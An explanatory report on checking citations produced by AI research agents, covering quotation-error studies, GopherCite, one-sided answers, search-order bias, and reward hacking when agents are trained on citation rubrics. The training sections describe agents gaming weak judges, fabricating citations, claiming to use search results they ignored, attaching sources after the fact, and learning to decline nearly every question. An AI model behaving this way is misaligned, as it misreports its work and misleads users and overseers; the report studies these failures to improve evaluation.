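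Their update, Baethge and Jergas (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. An estimated 16.9% of quotations contained errors, including 8.0% with major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s, so the lower total doesn't mean that authors had become more careful. Many of the older studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, which overstates the error rate because an article often cites the same reference more than once. The update corrects for this by assuming an average of 1.56 quotations per reference, and the same correction gives 17.0% for the original 28 studies.

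The leading companies' models did worse in the test by Onweller and colleagues, where 23% to 61% of citations were unsupported, but differences in method make the two sets of figures hard to compare.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a survey of 220 papers, which reported that researchers had held anywhere from 1 to 96 focus groups, with a median of five. The survey team checked 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% had treated these figures as a recommendation for how many groups to hold. A verbatim check would miss this mistake, because an agent could make it while quoting the survey's numbers exactly.

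Baethge and Jergas add that an accurate quotation passes on a false claim if the quoted work is wrong. GopherCite, DeepMind's 2022 question-answering system, showed how often this can happen.

### GopherCite: supported but false

Menick and colleagues built GopherCite by fine-tuning Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. GopherCite wrote an answer, a document title and a quotation as a single string, with a different kind of bracket around each. In an example about the cartoon Scooby-Doo, the answer is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence from that article which lists the characters. Once the model had opened the bracket for the quotation, software restricted it to text from the document. Without this restriction, the fine-tuned model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time.

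The system sent each question to Google Search and had the model write up to 64 answers from the results. A smaller model then chose among them. Menick and colleagues trained the smaller model on 33,242 pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. It was given the quotation but not the document, because users would see only the quotation too. As a result, a cropped quotation that misled readers could make an answer more likely to be chosen.

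Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether it was supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). An answer can be one without the other. For example, GopherCite's answer to why strawberries have their seeds on the outside was that they are the only fruit with seeds there. The raters found this supported by the quoted page but not plausible as an explanation.

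The best versions gave supported and plausible answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 requests for an explanation. Reference answers with evidence that people chose reached 83.5% on the factual questions. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its scores rose to about 90% on factual questions and 80% on explanations. Gopher is far weaker than current models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

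On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters marked 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible. When they judged the same answers without the quotations, using lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. Only 22.4% were truthful at all, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible but false. The original Gopher, which didn't quote anything, was truthful more often (31.0%), partly because it gave fewer informative answers.

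Some of these errors came from taking a source literally, as with the Red Bull slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters marked this answer as supported too, although they had been told to reject answers they knew to be false. Their comments suggest they realised the answers weren't literally true.

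In both cases, the raters could see what kind of source it was, so more context would not have changed their verdict. They needed a clearer rule about what that kind of source can support. Under the sample criterion for the hospital report, publicity counts only as evidence of what the seller says. A general rubric could apply the same rule to fiction, satire and opinion.

Menick and colleagues warned that quotations can still be cherry-picked. A study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. They argued that a list of trusted websites wouldn't solve this, because even good sources contain errors and no list covers every subject. They suggested training a second agent to quote evidence against the claim.

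### One-sided answers to debate questions

The medical meta-analyses explicitly exclude selective citation, because an author can choose sources unfairly and still describe each one correctly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured a related problem in their DeepTRACE audit of September 2025. They asked commercial search and research systems 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of controversies. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the view implied by the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for that view and one against it.

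The table gives the results for the deep research systems. The last column covers all 303 questions in the audit, including 135 from experts in various fields.

| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% |

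GPT-5's research mode supported its statements much better than the others, and its answers averaged 142 statements. But more than half of its answers to debate questions left out one of the two sides entirely. So a good citation score isn't evidence that a report is balanced.

The definition of one-sided is lenient in that a single sentence about the other side is enough to pass. But many of the questions ask for one side. An answer to "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" that gives only reasons why it can't is doing what the user requested. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues see this as a fault. In their example, GPT-5's research mode took the side a question implied, then took the opposite side when they reversed the wording. They had people check samples of the judge's verdicts on support and confidence, but no such check of the labels "for" and "against" appears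 in the main text. The systems have also changed since the tests in August 2025.

The audit examines the finished answer, so it can't tell whether an agent found contrary evidence and left it out or never found it.

### Why the documents an agent reads are a selective sample

If the HomeSafe agent's first search turns up a favourable trial, it may search for more about that trial, open other favourable results and stop once it has enough for a report. Each citation can be accurate even if most of the studies the agent could have read are unfavourable. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly.

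Small differences at the start of a search can also grow. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a public research agent the same question and first query twice, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing ones first. By the fourth search, the agent was sending different queries in 64% of these pairs and had chosen a different sequence of documents in 75%. Chance affects which sources a tool cites, too. According to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), about 70% of the cited references changed between two runs of an identical prompt, even with the most consistent research tool tested.

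Xiao and colleagues try to estimate what all the available documents would have shown. They fix a pool of documents in advance and give each one a score from −1 (fully against the claim) to +1 (fully for it). The target is the pool's average score. The simplest estimate is the average score of the documents the agent read, but this is biased if the agent is more likely to open favourable ones.

Their correction gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open. Suppose the pool has ten studies of HomeSafe, four favourable (+1) and six unfavourable (−1), so the target is −0.2. At each step, the agent has a 1 in 5 chance of opening any particular favourable study and a 1 in 30 chance of opening any particular unfavourable one. In five steps it would typically open four favourable studies and one unfavourable one, for an average of +0.6. To correct this, divide each score by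 the number of studies times the chance of opening that study:

- A favourable study counts as 1 / (10 × 1/5) = 0.5.
- An unfavourable study counts as −1 / (10 × 1/30) = −3.

The corrected average is (4 × 0.5 − 3) / 5 = −0.2, which is the right answer. But a short search can easily go wrong. If the agent happens to open two unfavourable studies instead of one, the estimate is −0.9, and if it opens none, it is +0.5.

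To reduce this noise, Xiao and colleagues first have a model predict every document's score from information available before the search, and correct only the prediction errors. The full formula is

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × the sum of (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p* × *s*) over the documents opened

Here *Y* is the score of an opened document, *m* is its predicted score and *m̄* is the average prediction for the pool. *N* is the number of documents in the pool and *K* is the maximum number of search rounds. The probability of choosing that document is *p*, and the probability that the search lasts until that round is *s*. The last step, shrinkage, moves the estimate part of the way back towards *m̄*.

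The team tested this on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews and on 36 debate topics that it gave to the public agent. In the table, "error" is the estimate's average distance from the pool's true average, and "order effect" is how much the estimate changes when the ranking puts opposing documents first instead of supporting ones. Lower is better for both.

| Estimate | Reviews: error | Reviews: order effect | Public agent: error | Public agent: order effect |
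|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| Correction with shrinkage | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with averaging the documents read, the full method reduced the error by 9% on the medical reviews and 60% with the public agent, and reduced the order effect by 39% and 87%. Little of the 60% reduction came from the correction. Predicting every document's score and ignoring what the agent read would have achieved about 97% of it. On the medical reviews, the correction without shrinkage did slightly worse than the simple average. Even the full method put the public agent's evidence in the wrong category (for, against or neutral) 31% of the time, compared with 49% for the simple average.

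The method also needs information that graders rarely have. Xiao and colleagues replaced the public agent's web search with a fixed set of documents and recorded the probability of choosing each one. A commercial agent on the open web has no fixed set, and those probabilities usually aren't recorded. If the agent could never have opened some of the documents, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. When the agent could never have opened half the documents and the rest average +0.6, the range is −0.2 to +0.8, which is too wide to show whether HomeSafe works.

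The target isn't the truth either. By default, every document counts equally, so six small, poor trials would outweigh four large, careful ones.

### Showing the judge the surrounding text

The simplest protection against cropping is to give the judge the text around the quotation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which deals with legal citations, uses a prompt that includes the cited pages. The judge must confirm that the quoted words appear there and that the pages support the specific claim, not just that the case is about the same area of law. A judge given the page from the HomeSafe study would see the words "no significant change overall".

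This adds little text for a judge to read. Including 150 words on each side of a quotation adds 45,000 words for 150 claims, compared with 900,000 words if the judge received the whole cited page for every claim. The extra text matters more for human checkers, as the students in Guan's study took over three times as long with passages as with short anchored spans.

A judge can mistake incomplete context for complete context. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked judges whether cited documents were still in force and gave them a record of which ones had been replaced. When entries were missing from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer replaced documents than they did from the texts alone. When the record was labelled as incomplete, three of the four judges recovered most of that loss. A judge that sees two paragraphs of a study could similarly assume that the rest contains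 nothing important. The grader should therefore label the excerpt as incomplete and include the study's summary, which is likely to give the overall result.

A grader could measure how much the surrounding text helps by cropping 50 sound quotations so that they mislead, then having the judge assess them with and without that text. The surrounding text can't help if the contrary result is in another paper.

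### Requiring the strongest contrary source

A criterion could require the report to cite the strongest source against its main conclusion and explain why the conclusion still stands. This adds only a few claims to check, but the agent chooses the source and has a reason to choose a weak one.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case like this. Claude Sonnet 5 had to name the weakest point in its analysis and say what would change its conclusion. It had taken its main hypothesis directly from the paper it was studying, but the only weakness it named was that one causal link was inferred rather than directly observed. It never questioned the hypothesis and still received full marks. The HomeSafe agent could do the same by citing a critic who thinks the nurses should call more often.

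If the rubric names the main contrary studies, the agent doesn't get to choose which ones to cite. But requiring contrary sources can create false balance when nearly all the evidence points one way. The agent should be allowed to report that it found no serious contrary source if it attaches its search queries.

Sources that contradict a claim need the same checks as any others. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single plausible document with a wrong answer could lead agents to confident, well-cited but false conclusions, even when they could still access the correct records.

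### Using an opposing agent

An opposing agent searches for evidence against the report's claims, so the agent that wrote the report no longer chooses the contrary sources. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a similar approach.

In one study, specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from research reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden some claims with known answers among these, most of them altered to make them wrong. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. An agent then checked the same claims against the wider literature and presented its evidence wherever it disagreed with the specialists, who decided which judgment was right. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%.

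The first-round results suggest that the specialists weren't simply copying the agent. The agent was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, the specialists alone on 61%, and the specialists after seeing the agent's evidence on 80%. That evidence led them to correct 22% of their verdicts and to abandon a correct one in only 3% of cases. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again, since no group did so without an agent. The agent also checked the claims neutrally, while the opponent Menick and colleagues had in mind would always argue against a claim.

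The strongest agent based on GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or $174 for a report with 150 claims. Checking ten related claims at a time reduced this to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell from 83% to 76%. It would make sense to pay the full price for the ten most important claims in the HomeSafe report, about $12 in total. Expert time costs far more. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours to build their set of 944 claims. However, about two thirds of the experts' effort on the test claims went into the first round, before any agent was involved.

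The opponent's objections need evidence too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* accepts a refutation only if it copies the disputed words from the claim and quotes text incompatible with them. For HomeSafe, the opponent would pair "readmissions fell 18%" with "there was no significant change overall". Software can check that both quotations are genuine before the judge reads them.

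An opponent may be more useful while the research is still under way. In a case from *FALCA* (2026), a second agent found biographical and geographical facts that ruled out the first agent's candidate answer, so the first agent searched again and found the right person. That is only one example, and such checks don't catch everything. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents by giving them credible-looking documents with false information. Defences applied before and after the research made the agents less likely to adopt the false conclusions but didn't eliminate the problem.

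### Auditing the search log

If the developer makes available a log of the agent's queries, search results and opened pages, a grader can use it to find choices that the report leaves out. The grader can check whether the HomeSafe agent ever searched for something like "HomeSafe no effect", whether it opened the full study or only the summary, and which results it skipped. Reading a list of 30 queries takes a few minutes.

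But an agent can learn to add one critical query and ignore the results. An audit that changes the search and checks whether the conclusion changes too is harder to fool. The grader could reverse the order of the search results, or ask both "Why does HomeSafe work?" and "Why doesn't HomeSafe work?" If the agent reaches opposite conclusions about the same programme, neither report is a good basis for a decision.

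Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches to measure such effects. Letting the agent choose documents, instead of choosing them at random, had a moderately consistent effect on the evidence it read across three repetitions, with a reliability of 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The effect of letting the agent decide when to stop was hardly consistent, at 0.10. The method for estimating the pool's average can't replace these comparisons, because it is designed to give the same answer however the agent searches, which removes the difference the auditor wants to see.

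One extra run isn't enough either, since an agent can cite mostly different sources even when nothing has changed. Running each wording three times means paying for six reports instead of one, which is reasonable when deciding whether to introduce HomeSafe in 40 hospitals but too expensive for routine grading.

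## What happens when models are trained on citation scores

Developers also use rubric scores to train agents. WebGPT and GopherCite learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, but in many newer systems an LLM judge supplies much of the reward. If the judge has a weakness, training can teach the agent to pad its reports or crop its quotations.

### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader gives each one a reward, and software adjusts the model so that it writes more answers like the high-scoring ones. When the grader uses a rubric, the reward can be the rubric score. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested this on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, models trained with its best version scored up to 31% higher than models trained on a judge's overall ratings.

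A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to one question with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an agent writes eight versions of the HomeSafe report. Seven get a reward of 0.6. The eighth is no better, but the judge wrongly accepts one of its citations and gives it 0.7. Its advantage is about +2.6, while each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they would be the same if the judge's mistake had added only 0.01 to the reward.

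A judge's mistake slightly distorts one score in a single evaluation, but during training the agent has many chances to find the mistake and then exploits it repeatedly. In their medical experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues graded about a million answers, with 16 answers to each of 12,519 questions in each of five passes through the data. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of bad citation, some answers will contain one by chance, and training will make that kind more common. An agent can therefore exploit even a judge with a low average error rate if the judge's errors follow a pattern that the agent can reproduce.

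The problem may get worse as the agent improves. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue from a theoretical analysis that the reward errors that matter most are at the top of the scale, where the reward can't reliably separate excellent answers from great ones.

### Rewards that are too easy to earn

A reward that counts citations without opening them would be especially easy to exploit. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* trained a small model to predict preferences from surface features of citations, without information on whether the sources existed. This model preferred answers from models with instruction and preference training to answers from their untuned base versions 86% of the time, because it favoured more citations. The tuned models had a fabrication rate of 56.7%, compared with 4.8% for the base versions. The study didn't vary the reward during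 training, so it can't show that rewards caused the difference. The tuned models may have been better at following an instruction to cite.

*DEEPRUBRIC* does check support, but it also pays for form:

citation reward = 0.6 × F1 for support + 0.4 × format score

A report whose citations are perfectly formatted but support none of its claims could still score 0.4. The judge may also call a statement "fully supported" when the source supports "most information" in it. Training on that verdict gives an agent little incentive to add "among patients under 65" to "Readmissions fell 18%", even when the source limits the finding to that group.

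Penalties for excessive citation can also have unwanted effects. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a system for writing and answering peer reviews, deducts reward for more than 3.5 citations per source. This discourages an agent from attaching the same few sources to everything, but it would also penalize a report that took ten results from one long study. The agent could avoid the penalty by adding sources it doesn't need.

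Rewarding an agent for admitting that it lacks evidence can teach it to decline nearly every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a search agent a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining to answer. When they trained it without first showing it examples of good searches, it declined 99.9% of the questions. The formula for the advantage probably explains part of this. If seven answers to a hard question are wrong and the eighth is a refusal, the refusal's reward of 0.05 gives it an advantage of +2.6, the same as a correct answer would get in its place.

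To address this, the team rewarded refusals more on questions that an earlier version of the agent usually got wrong, and less when the agent refused too often. For an agent that had seen examples first, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

### Citation-aware rubric rewards

Search agents often train on questions with short answers, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. An agent can then check only the last clue in a question and still get full reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for documenting every step. The training questions are puzzles that software generates from a network of linked facts, with most of the names removed.

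Here is an invented example. "A company sells a programme that 40 hospitals were using on 1 March 2026 to reduce readmissions. In which city was the company's founder born?" The question leaves out four names: the city, the founder, the company and the programme. Before training starts, a language model lists these names and splits the question into statements about them. Each statement becomes a rubric criterion.

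The agent searches the web and writes an answer with citations. The grading then has three steps:

1. **Names.** The judge looks for the name that the answer gives to each hidden person, place or thing. A statement gets no credit if any of its names is missing.
2. **Support.** Software collects the text that the agent saw from the pages it cites. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each statement, with the names filled in.
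3. **Connection.** Software starts at the final answer and finds the supported statements that mention it, then the supported statements that share a name with those, and so on. A statement that it can't reach gets no credit.

Suppose the agent correctly answers "Leeds" and names everything, but none of its pages confirms that the company sells HomeSafe.

| Statement | Supported | Connected to the answer |
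|---|---|---|
| The founder was born in Leeds | Yes | Yes |
| The founder started the company | Yes | Yes |
| The company sells HomeSafe | No | No |
| 40 hospitals were using HomeSafe | Yes | No |

The fact about the 40 hospitals has good evidence, but nothing links it to the founder. The rubric reward is therefore 2 out of 4:

rubric reward = connected statements / all statements

The full reward combines this with the correctness of the answer, which is 1 or 0:

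reward = (1 − *α*) × correctness + *α* × correctness × (rubric reward / highest rubric reward in the group)

Zhang and colleagues set *α* to 0.3. If another attempt at the question connected all four statements, the Leeds answer gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A correct answer with no evidence gets 0.7, and a wrong answer gets 0, however well the agent documented it.

This last rule matters on hard questions, where most attempts may be wrong. If wrong answers still earned credit for citations, the best-documented one could score above the group's average, and training would make it more likely. Before any reinforcement learning, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 14.1% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. It scored 17.5% after training under the normal rule, but 13.3% when the team gave rubric credit to every attempt.

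The connection step also prevented a form of cheating. Without it, the same model's score fell to 15.1%, and the team reports that agents learned to find names that fit individual statements but were unrelated to the answer.

In the support step, software reads at most 20 cited pages. The judge checks each statement against all the cited pages together, so without this cap the agent could cite every page it had opened and leave the judge to find the evidence. Pooling the pages also means nothing checks whether a citation is next to the claim it supports. A traceability criterion has to include that check, because a reader will open the link beside the claim.

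The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter model that could handle 128,000 tokens of text. The last two columns come from a set of BrowseComp questions that all three versions solved, with an average of 10.1 statements each.

| Training | BrowseComp score | Pages cited | Statements connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | 20.5% | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Then rewards for correct answers | 18.9% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
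| Or then citation-aware rewards | 24.8% | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers made it slightly worse than before and led it to cite fewer pages. Citation-aware rewards helped, but the agent still connected only about half of the statements on questions it had answered correctly. It cited 4.3 pages on average, so it probably rarely reached the cap of 20.

People who checked 164 of the judge's support verdicts agreed with 95.1% of them. But the answers being judged came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the check provides little evidence of how the judge performed once the agent had adapted to it.

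The method depends on questions that list every fact to find, and someone who asks for a report on HomeSafe doesn't supply such a list. The trained 30B model still scored higher on DeepResearch Bench, at 41.99 compared with 39.30 after training on correct answers alone. But that score measures report quality, so it doesn't show that the citations were better.

### Agents that ignore what they find

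An agent can also run searches it doesn't use and answer from memory. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They gave an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, an extra source of information and retrained it with rewards for correct formatting and correct answers. Web searches came to make up 94.6% of its tool calls, and only 3.2% of calls opened a page.

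They also replaced the text of some search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then carried on. The paper prints one example and describes the behaviour as consistent, but doesn't report how often it happened.

In Proof-of-Use, the agent must say after each tool call whether the results were helpful and, if so, list the ID numbers of the useful ones. The reward is the average of three parts:

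- The citation reward is +1 for each step in which the declaration is well formed and consistent and the IDs exist, and −1 otherwise.
- The perturbation reward tests whether the agent's opinion of the evidence changes when the evidence does.
- The answer reward at first depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the final answer. As the agent improves, correctness counts for more.

For the perturbation reward, software picks a step and changes what the agent saw. If the agent called the results helpful, the software replaces the cited text with text on another subject and measures how likely the agent is to say "helpful" now. A fall from 90% to 20% earns 0.7, and no change earns 0. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, and the reward increases with the rise in the agent's probability of saying "helpful".

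With access to the same sources, the new agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on the benchmark HotpotQA, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. On PopQA, which neither had trained on, the new agent scored 61.2% and DeepResearcher scored 54.5%. When the team added a useless tool to a biomedical test, the new agent's score fell less, from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

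The perturbation test is weaker than it sounds because it changes the subject of the text, so an agent could do well by calling any passage on the right subject helpful. To test whether a passage supports a claim, the software would have to make smaller changes, such as turning "under 65" into "over 65" in the HomeSafe study. Rewarding the agent for trusting an invented passage could also make the agent easier to mislead.

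The judge that compared answers with evidence was GPT-4o mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues chose as their example of a weak judge for training.

### Gains that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. GPT-4o mini gave the rewards in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers at regular intervals, but its grades did not affect training.

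To separate learning from cheating, the team looked at criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel (medical, science) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
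|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini as judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the panel thought the answers didn't meet. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 while the training reward kept climbing. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the score reached 0.316. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge rose by about the same amount.

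The team trained each combination only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The panel can also be wrong, although its rejections agreed fairly well with experts' verdicts in a separate test (macro-F1 of about 0.8).

Developers may want to stop training before the damage starts, but grading with a panel of three frontier models to find that point is expensive. The paper offers a cheaper signal. The model writes some answers with access to the rubric, and software measures how much less likely the model would be to write them without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

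A better judge doesn't fix a rubric that mostly rewards adding content. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. In the medical run with the stronger judge, answers became nearly three times as long. The panel's ratings, made without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness.

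### Errors that a traceability criterion invites

The judge wrongly gave credit for partly met criteria, for loose topical matches, and for points the answer only implied or left out. Each kind of error made up about a third of the total. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

A traceability criterion is vulnerable to all three, and partial credit is probably the biggest danger. The sample criterion for the hospital report has many parts, and a judge may stop checking once it finds "18%" in the quotation. An agent in training would then learn to get the number right and neglect the rest. Judging each part separately would make this less likely.

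Judges are also likely to fill gaps in the evidence. For example, a judge could easily infer from the study that HomeSafe caused the fall in readmissions. The criterion can limit this without banning all inference, which would go too far. It can list the permitted steps, as the sample criterion does with arithmetic, and require the judge to copy the words that establish everything else.

Research agents usually find pages on the right subject, so with almost every citation there is a risk that a judge will accept a page for being on topic, even if it doesn't support the claim. A judge that also gives a separate verdict on relevance can record that a page is on topic without counting it as support.

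*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using software checks wherever possible and showing the judge only the context it needs for each criterion. The verbatim check fits the first recommendation because a report's wording can't make software find a quotation that isn't in the source. The second recommendation needs care, because if the judge sees only the quotation, an agent can learn to crop it misleadingly.

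Developers could look for such weaknesses before training a real agent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives judges known biases and studies how those biases lead to reward hacking. A developer could test citation scoring the same way, by making a judge accept any quotation that contains the right number and seeing how soon the agent starts dropping the patient group.

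### Citations added after the answer

Training a model on support scores can't show whether it used the sources it cites. The model may write an answer it learned in training and then look for a passage to attach. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

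Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. After the model answered a question, they copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", into a document that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked again. When they put the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document for it in 12% of the answers that repeated the phrase. The figure was 55% for documents that the model had cited for something else, and 57% for documents that it had identified as relevant but hadn't cited.

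In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with smaller models and added a control without the planted words. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still available.

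The control matters because a model may cite a document whether or not it has been altered. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in documents that the answer already cited elsewhere, and the model cited those documents somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, it cited the documents every time.

They therefore rely mainly on relevant documents that the model hadn't cited. The table shows how often a claim's citation moved to such a document after they inserted words from the claim into it. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards based mainly on correct answers.

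| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For Qwen, about one citation in seven moved on two of the Wikipedia-based sets and one in eleven on the third. These rates are far below Command R+'s 57%, perhaps partly because the rules differed. Command R+ could cite several documents for the same phrase, so a citation to the altered document counted even if the model also kept its original one, whereas Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence.

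Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant change was a decline of 3.0 percentage points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since an agent loses no reward by citing the wrong passage. But the test could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more. Seven points is half of Qwen's rate on Natural Questions, so the test could easily have missed a one-third improvement in that rate. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training.

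Both experiments measure how often a model cites the altered passage, which may differ from how often it post-rationalises in normal use. A model that already knows the answer could pass the test by keeping its original citation, even if it never used that source. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions.

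They suggest planting words in the same way during training and penalising the agent when its citation moves. They did not train an agent with this penalty in their study. The agent might avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the last few words of every passage, since the planted words always come at the end.

### Does it matter if the source supports the claim?

Whether the agent used a study or found it after writing the claim matters little to a reader checking one sentence. If the study confirms what the HomeSafe report says about readmissions, the reader can verify the sentence either way. People often write a sentence from memory and look up the reference afterwards. A traceability criterion should pass such a post-rationalised citation, and the grader usually couldn't identify it anyway, because it can look exactly like a faithful one.

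A support check also catches the crudest cases. A careful judge would reject the cartoon summary because it doesn't show who played the Joker in the film, though a judge that only looks for matching words might accept it.

Whether a cited source actually shaped the answer matters more when the reader can't check everything. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and a mistake can have serious consequences. Readers in these fields may take a citation as a sign that the agent consulted the source and let it shape the answer. But an agent that already believed HomeSafe worked may have searched only for sources that agreed.

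Post-rationalisation also makes an agent slow to reflect changes in the evidence. If a correction changed the study's figure from 18% to 8%, an agent that relied on the study would change its report, while one that relied on memory might repeat 18% and cite the corrected study. A support check would catch the error afterwards, but a developer can test for post-rationalisation in advance. Wallat and colleagues propose that altering the relevant information in a cited document should change either the statement or the evidence the model uses for it. The developer could edit the number in the agent's copy of the study and run the task again. If the report still gives 18% and cites the edited copy, the agent didn't get the number from that copy.
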